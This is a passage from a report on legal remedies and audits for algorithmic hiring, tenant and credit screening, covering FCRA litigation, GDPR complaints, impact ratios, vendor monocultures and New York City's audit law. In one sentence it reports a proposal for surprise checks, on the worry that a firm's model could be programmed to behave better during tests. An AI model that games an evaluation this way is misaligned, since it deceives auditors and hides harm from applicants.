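### Whether human reviewers correct the machine

European law and Colorado's statute both rely on a person to notice the software's mistakes. Experiments on whether people do notice them have had mixed results, some of them discouraging.

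*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 528 people screened CVs with or without simulated AI recommendations. Participants chose candidates of different races at about the same rate when they had no recommendations or unbiased ones. When the AI favoured one group, participants did too, choosing the favoured candidates about 90% of the time in some conditions. The recommendations influenced them even when they thought the advice was poor.

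Professional recruiters can also become less careful as the software improves. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua gave 181 recruiters AI advice of varying quality. Those who had better AI put in less effort and judged applications less accurately than those who had worse AI. An employer that buys a more accurate system could therefore lose some of the benefit because its staff check its advice less carefully.

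Reviewers who overrule the software are not necessarily right. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that introduced a test for low-skilled service jobs. Managers who more often hired against its recommendations ended up with workers who left sooner. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that, among the American bail judges it covered, 90% did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better.

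A reviewer has to be good to improve on even a fairly inaccurate system. Suppose 100 rejected applicants ask for a review, and the employer should have accepted ten of them. A reviewer who reverses half of the wrong rejections and only a tenth of the correct ones will let in five good applicants and nine bad ones. If those nine are costly, the employer will be tempted to tell reviewers to reverse very few rejections.

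The most hopeful evidence comes from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. Because of a technical fault, the system sometimes displayed the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with the correct ones and found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault. They could form their own view from the caller's account and the family's records.

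None of these studies tested an appeal, in which an applicant tells the reviewer what is wrong. This information should help, because a recruiter who reads "the conviction belongs to someone with a different middle name" has something specific to check. The Allegheny result is also a reason to give reviewers the underlying records. Hiding the score until they have formed an opinion would be sensible too, because the people screening CVs readily followed bad advice.

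### What it would mean to correct a prediction

Some inferences are either true or false. If a model wrongly infers that the bookkeeper earns $40,000 or has never managed staff, she can show that it is wrong. A prediction is harder to dispute. If a vendor gives her a 35% chance of leaving within a year, and the hospital hires her and she stays for ten years, that does not prove the figure wrong, because it allowed for a 65% chance that she would stay.

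The prediction can still be wrong in other ways. The vendor may have made an ordinary, correctable error, such as using somebody else's job history or miscalculating the score. Or the model may be badly calibrated, meaning that its percentages do not match how often people leave. If 200 people get a score of 35% and 70 of them leave, the figure was about right for the group, although 130 people stayed. If only 20 leave, the model overstated the group's risk, but none of the 200 could discover this from her own case.

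Section 611 is little help here, because it concerns the accuracy and completeness of information, and the screening firm can say that the model did produce 35% from correct data. But courts sometimes treat a technically true entry as inaccurate if its presentation is misleading, a principle the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California mentions in the Experian case. An applicant might use this principle against a firm that labelled her "likely to leave" because of a 35% chance.

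In 2017, the European Court of Justice ruled on the case of Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland who had failed an exam and wanted to see his script. The Court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were personal data, but that the right to correction did not let him change his wrong answers, because the script accurately recorded what he had written. It would have been inaccurate if, say, someone had mistakenly put another candidate's answers under his name. By the same reasoning, the bookkeeper could have a score corrected if the vendor had calculated it from a stranger's conviction, but probably not just because she thought it was too low.

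In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Wachter and Mittelstadt argued that this leaves people with too little protection. They proposed that firms drawing important inferences should have to show in advance that the data are relevant and the method reliable, and that people should then be able to challenge unreasonable results. For the 35% score, the vendor would have to explain why a gap between jobs predicts leaving and show how accurate its predictions had been.

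There is reason to demand statistics from a vendor, even though an interviewer who thinks the bookkeeper seems restless doesn't have to produce any. A vendor may apply the same mistaken inference to applicants at a hundred employers, while an interviewer's hunch affects only the applicants for one job. The vendor also has the data to test its claim, which the bookkeeper lacks. Employers could still object that it is unfair to demand more of a model that predicts better than the interviewer does.

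In the meantime she can offer evidence the model lacked. If she spent the two-year gap caring for a parent who has since died, the gap would be a poor guide to how long she will stay. Nothing in her file is false, so the screening firm has nothing to correct, but a reviewer at the hospital could reasonably decide to disregard the gap.

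## Taking a violation to court or to a regulator

The bookkeeper can sue if the screening firm keeps the stranger's conviction in her file or the hospital never sends her a copy of the report. The FCRA relies heavily on private lawsuits, and it makes a losing defendant pay the winner's lawyer so that small claims are worth bringing. But since 2003 Congress and the Supreme Court have barred several kinds of claims from court, and the main federal regulator has dropped many of its cases. Europeans can complain to an authority for free, though those who claim compensation usually get little.

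### What a court can award under the FCRA

The damages a person can recover depend on whether the firm violated the Act negligently or willfully. For a negligent violation, section 617 entitles her to actual damages, such as lost wages, plus her costs and a reasonable lawyer's fee. For a willful violation, section 616, titled *Civil liability for willful noncompliance* in the U.S. Code, lets her claim between $100 and $1,000 instead of actual damages if she cannot prove a loss, and the court can add punitive damages. She must sue within two years of discovering the violation and within five years of the violation itself.

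The bookkeeper may well need that second option. Even without the conviction, her score would have been five points below the hospital's cutoff, so the screening firm can argue that its mistake was not the reason she didn't get the job. Even $1,000 is a weak deterrent. In the earlier example of a doubtful match, the hospital would ignore the match only if each false one cost it about $1,722 extra.

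State law offers few other ways to sue. Section 610(e) of the Act (text published by Duke University, 2021) bars people from suing for defamation, invasion of privacy or negligence over information they learned through the Act's disclosures. The main exception is for false information that someone supplied out of malice or to cause injury.

### When a violation is wilful

The Supreme Court defined "wilful" in *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), a case about car insurers that used credit reports to set premiums. Safeco charged two new customers more than its best rate without telling them that their credit reports were the reason. The Act required a notice when an insurer "increased" a charge, and Safeco thought a first premium could not be an increase.

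The Court held that Safeco had misread the Act but had not broken it wilfully. A wilful violation can be deliberate or reckless. But a company is reckless only if its reading of the Act carried a risk of breaking the law "substantially greater" than a careless reading would, in the passage quoted by the Federal Bar Association (2007). Safeco's reading had some basis in the text and had convinced a trial judge. No appeals court had rejected it, and the only contrary guidance was an informal letter from a member of the FTC's staff. A company's motives do not matter if its reading was reasonable, according to the opinion on FindLaw, so even a company that suspected it was breaking the law would not have done so wilfully.

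The defense that a company reasonably believed it was following the FCRA protects companies with new practices, since courts and regulators will not yet have considered them. *Marie Ann Fuges v. Southwest Financial Services* shows how long this protection can last. In 2011 a trial judge found that Southwest, which supplied information to a bank, could reasonably have believed that the FCRA did not cover its business. The judge never decided whether the Act did cover it, so the next company in the same business could make the same argument. Vendors of algorithmic scores such as Eightfold may also make it, now that the CFPB has withdrawn its guidance on them.

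*Safeco* also narrowed the duty to send a final notice. The Act requires one when a refusal is "based in whole or in part on" a report, and the Court took this to mean that the refusal would not have happened without the report. If the hospital would have rejected the bookkeeper anyway because of the gap in her CV, it probably owes her no notice, even though her report contained somebody else's conviction. The Court worried that people would ignore very common notices as junk mail. Justice Stevens objected that many people would never hear that their credit reports were costing them money.

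### The notice that applicants cannot sue over

Most courts would now dismiss a case like *Safeco* at the start. In 2003 Congress added the duty to send risk-based pricing notices as subsection (h) of section 615, and provided that sections 616 and 617, which let consumers sue, do not apply to failures to comply with "this section". If Congress had written "this subsection", only the pricing notices would have lost their private remedy, and that may be all it intended. But courts have mostly read the word literally, which also rules out private suits over the final notice due after a refusal, because that duty is in section 615 too. A ruling described by the law firm Severson & Werson cites a count of twenty decisions for the literal reading and one against.

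Under the U.S. Code, only federal agencies and officials may enforce section 615. Read literally, this bars the states from enforcing it too. The limit affects the bookkeeper less than it affects a tenant. She can still sue the hospital for failing to send her the report before rejecting her, because that duty is in section 604. Landlords and lenders have no such duty, so a tenant who gets no notice usually cannot sue over it.

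### TransUnion v. Ramirez

In February 2011, Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car at a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California. The dealer checked his credit and refused to finance the purchase because he seemed to be on a government "terrorist list," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled as terrorists by credit agency* (2021). His wife bought the car instead.

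The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals, with whom American businesses generally may not deal. TransUnion sold an alert that compared only customers' first and last names with those on the list. Ramirez's name was similar to one on the list but not identical.

When Ramirez asked for his file, TransUnion first sent him a copy that left out the alert. In a second mailing, it told him about the alert but omitted the summary of his rights that the Act requires, according to Nixon Peabody's *Son of Spokeo Article III standing in class actions* (2021). He sued on behalf of the 8,185 people who had received similar mailings during about seven months of 2011. They claimed that TransUnion's matching was unreasonable and that each mailing violated the Act.

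An appeals court had criticised the same product in *Cortez* in 2010, which made it hard for TransUnion to argue that the law was unclear. The jury found the violations wilful and awarded each person $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, according to *Standing and Privacy Harms*, a law review critique of the case. The total was just over $60 million, which an appeals court reduced to about $40 million.

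On 25 June 2021 the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the award by five votes to four in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that standing, the right to sue in federal court, requires a concrete harm, even if Congress has said that a violation entitles a person to damages. The harm must resemble one that courts have traditionally recognised. He compared a false terrorism alert to defamation, which requires that somebody else see the false statement. TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 people to third parties during those months, so those people had standing.

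The other 6,332 class members did not have standing. Greenberg Traurig's *No concrete harm no standing Supreme Court reverses judgment class members standing* reports that Kavanaugh compared their files to an insulting letter that is never sent. The risk that TransUnion would send the reports later might justify an injunction, but not damages. Only Ramirez could sue over the mailings, because nobody had shown that the defects in them harmed the rest of the class, or even that the rest had opened the envelopes.

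The ruling cut the possible statutory damages for the matching claim by 77%:

| | People | At $100 each | At $1,000 each | At the jury's $984.22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole class | 8,185 | $818,500 | $8,185,000 | about $8.06 million |
| People whose reports went out | 1,853 | $185,300 | $1,853,000 | about $1.82 million |

Punitive damages would shrink in the same way, from about $52 million to $11.8 million at the jury's rate. TransUnion had matched names just as carelessly for all 8,185 people, so most of the saving came from who happened to apply for credit that year.

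Justice Thomas, dissenting with the three liberal justices, thought that TransUnion's conduct had "long merited legal redress", as Barker (2021), in *Supreme Court Limits Consumer Suits in Win for TransUnion*, reports. In Thomas's view, Congress had given each person a right to an accurate file, and breaking a duty owed to an individual had always been enough for a lawsuit. Justice Kagan asked why it was speculative that a company which sells credit reports would sell one. The numbers support her. TransUnion sent out 23% of the reports in seven months. If it had gone on sending out the same share of the remainder every seven months, nearly 60% would have reached somebody within two years. (This is probably a little high, since some people rarely apply for credit.)

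The majority's comparison to defamation works fairly well for the matching claim but less well for the claim about incomplete files. Defamation law protects a person's reputation, while a copy of her file lets her find an error before it does damage. Jones Day's *Supreme Court Narrows Article III Standing in Damages Actions* (2021) notes that the disclosure rules exist so that people can correct their files before third parties see them. Under *Ramirez*, someone who uses the rules this way and catches the mistake in time has no claim for damages in federal court.

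### Proving that someone saw the error

The Court knew that 1,853 reports had gone out because both sides agreed on the number. A person suing alone may struggle to show that a report containing the false entry went out. Her file names the recent recipients of her reports, but it does not have to show what each report contained. The firm may have added the false entry after the landlord looked, or deleted it since. The landlord may also have seen only a negative recommendation, without the entry itself.

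Suppose a landlord rejected an applicant in January 2025 and she first requests her file in March 2026. The file shows a stranger's debt, but it may no longer name the landlord, because his request is more than a year old. She has two years from that discovery to sue, but she can't easily prove that anyone saw the debt. She can demand the firm's records if her lawsuit gets far enough, but first she has to give the court good reason to believe she was harmed.

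The bookkeeper is in a better position because many screening firms put a report together only when an employer orders one, so a false entry nearly always reaches an employer. *Ramirez* matters more for credit bureaus and other companies that keep permanent files.

People who lack standing in federal court may be able to sue in state court instead, because the FCRA allows lawsuits in any competent court and the constitutional standing requirement binds only federal courts. Thomas suggested that TransUnion might therefore gain little from the ruling. But state courts have their own rules on who may sue, and some are also strict.

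### The retreat of federal enforcement

A regulator does not need to find a customer who saw the error, which makes it the natural enforcer for mistakes that stay in a file. But the CFPB has been doing less of this work since early 2025. According to Goodwin, it dropped six FCRA lawsuits, though not the one against Experian. It dropped them "with prejudice", which means it cannot bring the same claims again. One of the six was against Acima, a lease-to-own company that the CFPB had accused of supplying inaccurate data about millions of people, according to *Fair Credit Reporting Act Regulatory Update* (Kuehn, Nicholls and Sarvadi, 2026).

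The CFPB also proposed to routinely inspect fewer firms. Since 2012 these inspections have covered companies that earn more than $7 million a year from consumer reporting, and in August 2025 the agency proposed raising the threshold to $41 million. It argued that inspecting smaller firms would divert its limited resources and that most of the companies it had examined earned more than $50 million. It estimated that at least six companies would still be subject to inspection. That might be reasonable for credit bureaus, since three of them handle most of the data, but less so for tenant screening, where housing advocates counted roughly 2,000 companies selling software.

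The FTC can still sue screening firms, employers and landlords under the Act. RealPage paid $3 million in 2018 and AppFolio paid $4.25 million in 2020 to settle FTC cases about inaccurate tenant reports. Both sums were civil penalties, which go to the government, not the tenants.

State attorneys general can sue under most of the FCRA too, and claim up to $1,000 on behalf of their residents for each wilful or negligent violation. They can also use their states' consumer laws. In January 2025 Equifax settled with New York over the coding error that had lowered the reported credit scores of more than 75,000 New Yorkers in 2022. It paid $725,000, or less than $10 per person affected.

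### Whether states can make stricter rules

States could fill more of the gap by passing their own laws, but the CFPB now argues that federal law overrides many of them. In a 2022 interpretation, it called the FCRA's power to override state law "narrow and targeted". Sixteen states then restricted the reporting of medical debt. The CFPB withdrew that interpretation in May 2025, and on 28 October it said in a new one that the FCRA generally overrides state laws on broad areas of credit reporting.

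The CFPB bases its argument on the Act's wording and history. The Act overrides state laws "with respect to" and "relating to" certain subjects, and the agency reads these phrases broadly, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor. Until 1996, the Act overrode only state laws that conflicted with it. Congress then reserved several subjects for federal law, and made that change permanent in 2003. The CFPB says Congress wanted one national credit market, which differing state rules would break up. Lenders do benefit when reports from different states contain the same kinds of information.

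Supporters of the states point out that Congress kept the old rule and added a list of exceptions. If the Act overrode everything to do with consumer reports, the list would be unnecessary. A federal appeals court took this view in *Consumer Data Industry Association v. Frey* (2022). It rejected the industry's claim that federal law overrode every state rule about the contents of reports, and sent a dispute over Maine's debt-reporting laws back to the trial court. This seems the better reading of the text, though how far each reserved subject extends is still very much open to argument.

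A Texas judge suggested otherwise in July 2025, before the CFPB issued its new interpretation. In a ruling that struck down a federal rule on medical debt, the judge said that a state law banning such debts from reports would also be invalid if the debts were coded as the FCRA requires. No state law was at issue, so the remark does not bind other courts. The CFPB's interpretation does not bind them either, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. In November 2025, California's attorney general reminded credit bureaus that reporting medical debt remained illegal in that state.

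For applicants, the argument matters most where state laws keep records such as old convictions or eviction filings out of reports. A screening firm facing a claim under one of these laws can now cite the CFPB in its defence.

Colorado's new law on automated decisions has a different weakness, because only the attorney general can enforce it. According to Lowenstein Sandler (2026), the attorney general must first give a company 60 days' notice to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless it is knowing or repeated. If the hospital never explains its refusal and the attorney general writes to it on 1 June, it can avoid a case by sending the explanation by 31 July. The law also requires the human review only where it is "commercially reasonable". Applicants can still sue for discrimination under Colorado's older laws, and the courts can divide the blame between the vendor and the employer.

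### Complaints and compensation in Europe

Under the GDPR, an applicant can complain for free to a data-protection authority in the country where she lives or works, or where the violation happened. The authority can order the firm to correct or delete data and can fine it. If the authority rejects her complaint, or tells her nothing for three months, she can take the authority to court. She can also sue the firm without complaining to the authority first.

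Two people in Germany complained to the data protection authority in Hesse about SCHUFA, the credit bureau. Courts had released them from their remaining debts after insolvency. The public register deleted this information after six months, but SCHUFA kept it for three years. The authority rejected their complaints and argued that courts could review its decision only to a limited extent. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that courts must review such decisions fully, and that a credit bureau may not keep the information longer than the public register does. The two did not have to show that a lender had seen the entry, a requirement that 6,332 people in *Ramirez* failed to meet.

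Fines can be larger than compensation. In 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company about €492,000. The company's software had rejected credit-card applications from people with good credit, and the company had failed to explain the decisions properly when the applicants asked.

Article 82 of the GDPR lets applicants claim compensation for financial and non-material damage, such as distress. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that an applicant must show that the violation caused her some damage, though the damage need not be serious. The firm must then pay unless it proves that it was not responsible. The Court has also said that Article 82 exists to compensate people, not to punish firms, so there are no punitive damages and no guaranteed minimum.

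The awards are accordingly small. A German phone company wrongly reported a customer's disputed debt to SCHUFA, and she claimed €6,000. She was awarded €500, which the Federal Court of Justice left in place in January 2025. That amount is within the American statutory range, but an American court could have added punitive damages and her lawyer's full fee.

Collective actions can make small claims worthwhile. Article 80 of the GDPR lets a non-profit organisation complain or sue for people who ask it to. Countries may also let it act without being asked, but not to claim compensation. A separate EU directive, in force since June 2023, requires every country to let approved organisations seek both court orders and compensation for groups of consumers. It covers breaches of the GDPR, so it could help borrowers and perhaps tenants. It probably won't help the bookkeeper, because a job applicant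 is not acting as a consumer.

### Whether evidence wins cases

In both America and Europe, the firm usually holds most of the evidence. In *Beyond Explanation* (2026), Matthew Stewart (not the Stewart of the New Jersey study) argues that people need access to this evidence more than they need explanations. He collected 168 disputes over algorithms from 2012 to 2025, in fields including employment, housing, credit and policing. He recorded how much evidence the challengers obtained and whether they succeeded, for example by winning in court or getting a settlement of at least $50,000.

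| Evidence obtained | Succeeded | Failed | Unresolved | Success rate when resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

Of the 109 resolved challenges with some evidence, 101 succeeded, compared with one of the 11 without. The six that failed despite full evidence were all against online platforms, and Stewart attributes these failures to a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Explanations seemed to make no difference. Among people with evidence, the success rate was 94% both for those who had received a detailed explanation and for those who had received none.

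Stewart says the gap "almost certainly" reflects which cases people bring and pursue, and does not claim that evidence caused the successes. An invented example shows how such a gap can arise even if evidence has no effect. Suppose 100 strong cases win 90% of the time and 100 weak ones win 10% of the time, with or without evidence. If people obtain evidence in 90 of the strong cases and ten of the weak ones, the success rate is 82% with evidence and 18% without.

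There are signs of this in the data. American plaintiffs can usually demand documents only after a judge has refused to dismiss the case, so a case that fails early lacks evidence because it failed. Seeing the algorithm would also not have helped much in five of the losses without evidence. Three were rulings that enforced arbitration agreements against Uber and Lyft drivers, and two were complaints on which the FTC took no action.

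The way Stewart chose and coded the cases also widens the gap between the numbers. He took consent decrees, larger settlements and formal findings from regulators' records. These are mostly successes by definition, and regulators have the power to demand documents. All 34 resolved cases with government backing had evidence and succeeded. In borderline cases, he recorded partial evidence if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim, which is more likely in a strong case. He even counted it as a success when Amazon examined a hiring tool and abandoned it on its own.

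The group without evidence is small, with 11 resolved cases in the main table, 13 in another and 14 in the full list. The counts differ partly because Stewart describes three cases as having evidence in one place and none in another, but the group's success rate is below 10% on any of them. The unresolved cases could affect the comparison more. If every open case with evidence failed and every open case without it succeeded, which is very unlikely, the success rates would be 72% with evidence and 64% without.

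Evidence mattered in some of the disputes. Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, lost his challenge in 2016 to the risk score used at his sentencing, and he could not check how a secret formula had produced it. In the case against the tutoring company iTutorGroup, by contrast, a rejected applicant applied again with a later date of birth and was offered an interview. The company eventually paid $365,000 to settle claims that its software rejected older people. Stewart's data cannot show how often evidence decides a case. A better test would compare similar cases before judges who differ in how readily they order firms to hand over documents.

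Stewart proposes letting every rejected applicant do what the iTutorGroup applicant did. For 30 days, each could send up to 50 altered versions of their application to the model that scored them and see how the score changed. The firm would not have to reveal how the model worked. Stewart also wants regulators to run unannounced checks, because the firm might program the model to behave better during tests, as some carmakers did with cars in emissions tests.

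The bookkeeper could remove the conviction and see her score rise from 45 to 65. If removing the medical bill as well raised it to 80, she would know that she had lost the interview because of her report, and that the hospital had been required to send her a notice. But the same test would show that the conviction alone was not the reason she lost the interview, and the screening firm would readily use that against her.

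## Testing a screening system across many applicants

Someone has to compare many applicants to find out whether the hospital's software turns down women or older people unusually often, or whether other hospitals in the city use the same model and will reject the bookkeeper too. She could learn a lot about herself from her file, and even more by sending altered applications through the software, but she couldn't find out either of these things that way.

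The comparison matters in law because an employer can discriminate without meaning to. Under the American doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral-looking test is unlawful if it puts a protected group at a substantial disadvantage and the employer cannot show that the job requires it.

### The impact ratio

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who pass. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate. Under guidelines they adopted in 1978, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Lawyers call this the four-fifths rule.

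Suppose the hospital's software screens applicants from two groups for two jobs:

| | Group A | Group B | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper | 50 of 100 pass | 30 of 100 pass | 0.60 |
| Porter | 40 of 100 pass | 56 of 100 pass | 0.71 |
| Both jobs together | 90 of 200 pass | 86 of 200 pass | 0.96 |

Each job fails the test, but the hospital as a whole passes easily because the two gaps run in opposite directions. The result can therefore depend on which figures are added together.

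Investigators also check whether chance could explain the gap. With 100 applicants in each group, the bookkeeping gap is about 2.9 standard errors, well above the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance. If five out of ten had passed in one group and three out of ten in the other, the ratio would still be 0.60, but the gap would be only 0.9 standard errors. Small employers rarely have enough applicants for the ratio to be convincing, whether or not it shows a disparity.

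A screening test can have a good ratio between two groups' pass rates and still fail to identify who can do the job. If the hospital tossed a coin for each applicant, both groups would pass at about the same rate, but the hospital would learn nothing about who can keep books.

### Three million applicants and one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data that applicants and employers don't normally have. The vendor pymetrics provided records of 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people submitted for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

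Applicants to these employers played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as altruism, processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the job from those of random people in its database. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommended those above 0.5, on average 58.2% of a position's applicants. The rest probably had little chance, since the average position drew 2,404 applications, too many for anyone to read.

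Researchers at pymetrics had earlier pooled all the vendor's applications to calculate impact ratios and found nothing that would normally prompt an investigation. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result with this method: the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, a ratio of about 0.90. But the researchers argued that the federal guidelines apply to each job separately. They looked at one position at a time and found an adverse impact on Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions with enough data, and on Asian applicants in 47 of 883. The 82 positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants, and the 47 received 15% of those from Asian applicants. If the models had recommended both groups at the rate of the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have passed.

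Those counts already allow for the low ratios that would appear by chance in a test of hundreds of positions. Without that correction, the share of positions with an adverse impact on Black applicants rises from 10.6% to 17.6%. Only about 40% of applicants stated their race, so the study probably missed some affected people and positions.

### The same people rejected everywhere

The study also tested whether one vendor's models repeatedly rejected the same people. Among people who applied to the same number of positions, it measured the share whom the models recommended for none.

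That share means little without a baseline, because some people will be unlucky every time. Suppose three employers each reject half of their applicants. If their decisions are unrelated, one applicant in eight fails at all three. If they all use the same model, half of the applicants do, although no employer has become any stricter. The study's baseline assumes unrelated decisions. If *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the selection rates of the *k* positions, the expected share of people rejected everywhere is

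(1 − *s*₁) × (1 − *s*₂) × … × (1 − *s*ₖ).

The actual share was higher than this for every number of applications. About 10% of people who applied to four positions got no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, the figure would have been about 3%. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, compared with 0.02% by the same rough calculation. The figure for four is much more reliable because it is based on 35,712 people. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the figure for ten, which has attracted attention because it sounds dramatic, describes about 21 people.

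Sharing a vendor explains some of this. Forty-two models served positions at more than one company, so anyone who applied to two of those companies through the same model got the same score twice, but few applicants did. More would have been affected by pymetrics' reuse of a person's game results for 330 days, which meant that a poor performance counted in every pymetrics application during that period.

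But the employers may also have wanted similar people. If some applicants are better at most jobs, even employers who judge them separately and accurately will reject the same people more often than the baseline predicts. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues examined an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. There, the baseline predicted repeated rejections almost exactly.

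The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and his colleagues designed their fictitious CVs to be equally appealing, so there were no poor candidates for every employer to turn down. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of how good the pymetrics applicants were. Their data show clearly that rejections cluster on the same people, but not how much of the clustering comes from mistaken rejections.

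However, they could work out how these people would have fared elsewhere, since a model always produces the same output for the same input. They ran 939 applicants through 495 models, and every applicant got at least 52 recommendations, though a recommendation only meant that a recruiter might read the application. Because people do not apply for 495 jobs, the researchers also simulated more realistic searches, limited to positions that shared applicants with the ones a person had actually applied for. In these searches, an applicant needed 25 applications to reduce the risk of getting no recommendation to below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

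The results come from one vendor whose games differ a lot from software that reads CVs, and nobody knows exactly how each employer used the recommendations. The results still point to a problem that rights of access and correction cannot fix. If ten models reject an applicant because of the same game results, all ten files are accurate, so the applicant has no error to correct.

### New York City's compulsory audits

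New York City was the first place to make employers publish impact ratios for hiring software. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers "automated employment decision tools" used in hiring and promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer using one must have an independent auditor calculate the tool's impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity every year, and must post a summary online. The employer must also tell candidates in the city about the tool and what it assesses. This notice must explain how to request an alternative, although the employer does not have to provide one.

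The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 and keeps using the software has still complied. But the published ratio may be used as evidence in a lawsuit.

Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means. The hospital would need an audit if it gave the score 40% of the weight and the interview and references 30% each, but not if it gave the score and the interview 40% each. Applicants cannot check which weights an employer uses.

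Few employers have published audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 in the law's first six months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had the websites of 391 employers searched by 155 students, who found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. The title refers to the fact that outsiders cannot tell why an employer has no audit on its website. The employer may be breaking the law, may not use such software, or may have decided that its software falls outside the law's definition.

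In nearly all the audits found, the reported ratios were above 0.8. The software may have been good, but an employer with a low ratio also has a strong reason to decide that the law does not apply and publish nothing. That silence does the employer no harm, because it has several innocent explanations. The unravelling argument, in which people assume the worst about anyone who stays silent, therefore does not hold here.

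In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a report on how the city had enforced the law in its first two years. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which is responsible for enforcement, relied mainly on complaints and received very few. One likely reason is that complaints were misdirected. When the Comptroller's staff rang the city's 311 helpline to complain about hiring software, 75% of the calls never reached the DCWP, according to DLA Piper. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

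The DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations, on matters such as the auditor's independence and the data used. Overall compliance may be even worse, because the DCWP had picked the 32 from published lists of companies with audits online, which left out every company that had posted nothing.

The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and closer scrutiny of audits. But it refused to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to study why complaints were so rare. This is a serious gap, because a candidate who never got the required notice is unlikely to know there is anything to complain about.

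Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, so an employer that ignored the law for a year could owe more than $500,000 for a single continuing violation. No fine under the law seems to have been made public. That could change under the DCWP's new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the FTC. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes an agency with more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list the automated employment tools they use.

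The measurement has a flaw that better enforcement would not fix. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's worked example appears to merge a vendor's data from several employers into one set of ratios. An audit of pymetrics done that way would have produced a ratio of about 0.90 for Black applicants and missed the 82 positions.

Other states have so far chosen different rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, even unintentionally, and has required them to give notice (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). Starting in October 2027, Connecticut will require detailed notices but not audits. Its courts may consider an employer's anti-bias testing in discrimination cases, so employers have a reason to test but no reason to publish a bad result.

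### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit can force a company to defend its results even if no audit exists. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and got none. In 2023 he sued Workday, rather than the employers, in federal court in California. His case does not depend on whether a score is a consumer report, which is the issue in *Kistler v. Eightfold*.

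American discrimination statutes apply to employers and their agents. Judge Rita Lin ruled in July 2024 that Workday could count as an agent if, as Mobley alleged, employers had delegated the task of rejecting candidates to its software. This theory suits the monoculture problem because it lets an applicant challenge software used by many employers in a single case. Suing the employers one by one would take more than 100 cases, each covering one rejection and perhaps involving too few applicants to show a pattern.

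In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action. People aged 40 or over could join if they had applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and had been denied a recommendation. Workday told the court that its software had been used to reject 1.1 billion applications in that period.

Workday denies discriminating. It says that its customers make the hiring decisions and control how they use the software, and that the software compares an applicant's qualifications with the job's requirements without looking at race, age or disability. It described the May ruling as a preliminary step based on allegations. Customers' control matters because the same software could have quite different effects on older people if one employer follows its recommendations strictly and another ignores them.

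Applicant records from many employers would help to settle this, but the court has refused to order Workday to hand over its customers' data. The plaintiffs may have to seek the records from the employers, who are not defendants and have little wish to be sued. The plaintiffs will then have to decide, as an auditor does, which records to combine. Older people apply for different jobs from younger people, so a gap between age groups in the combined figures could come from the mix of jobs, and a gap within some jobs could disappear when the figures are combined. The hearing on whether the case can proceed as a class action is set for 9 March 2027.

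In 2025, President Trump told agencies to stop enforcing disparate impact law where they could. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports a June 2026 memo in which the federal government argues that such enforcement contradicts Title VII, the main federal ban on job discrimination. The memo doesn't stop private plaintiffs like Mobley from suing, since Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, but they will get less help from federal agencies.

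### How lenders test their own models

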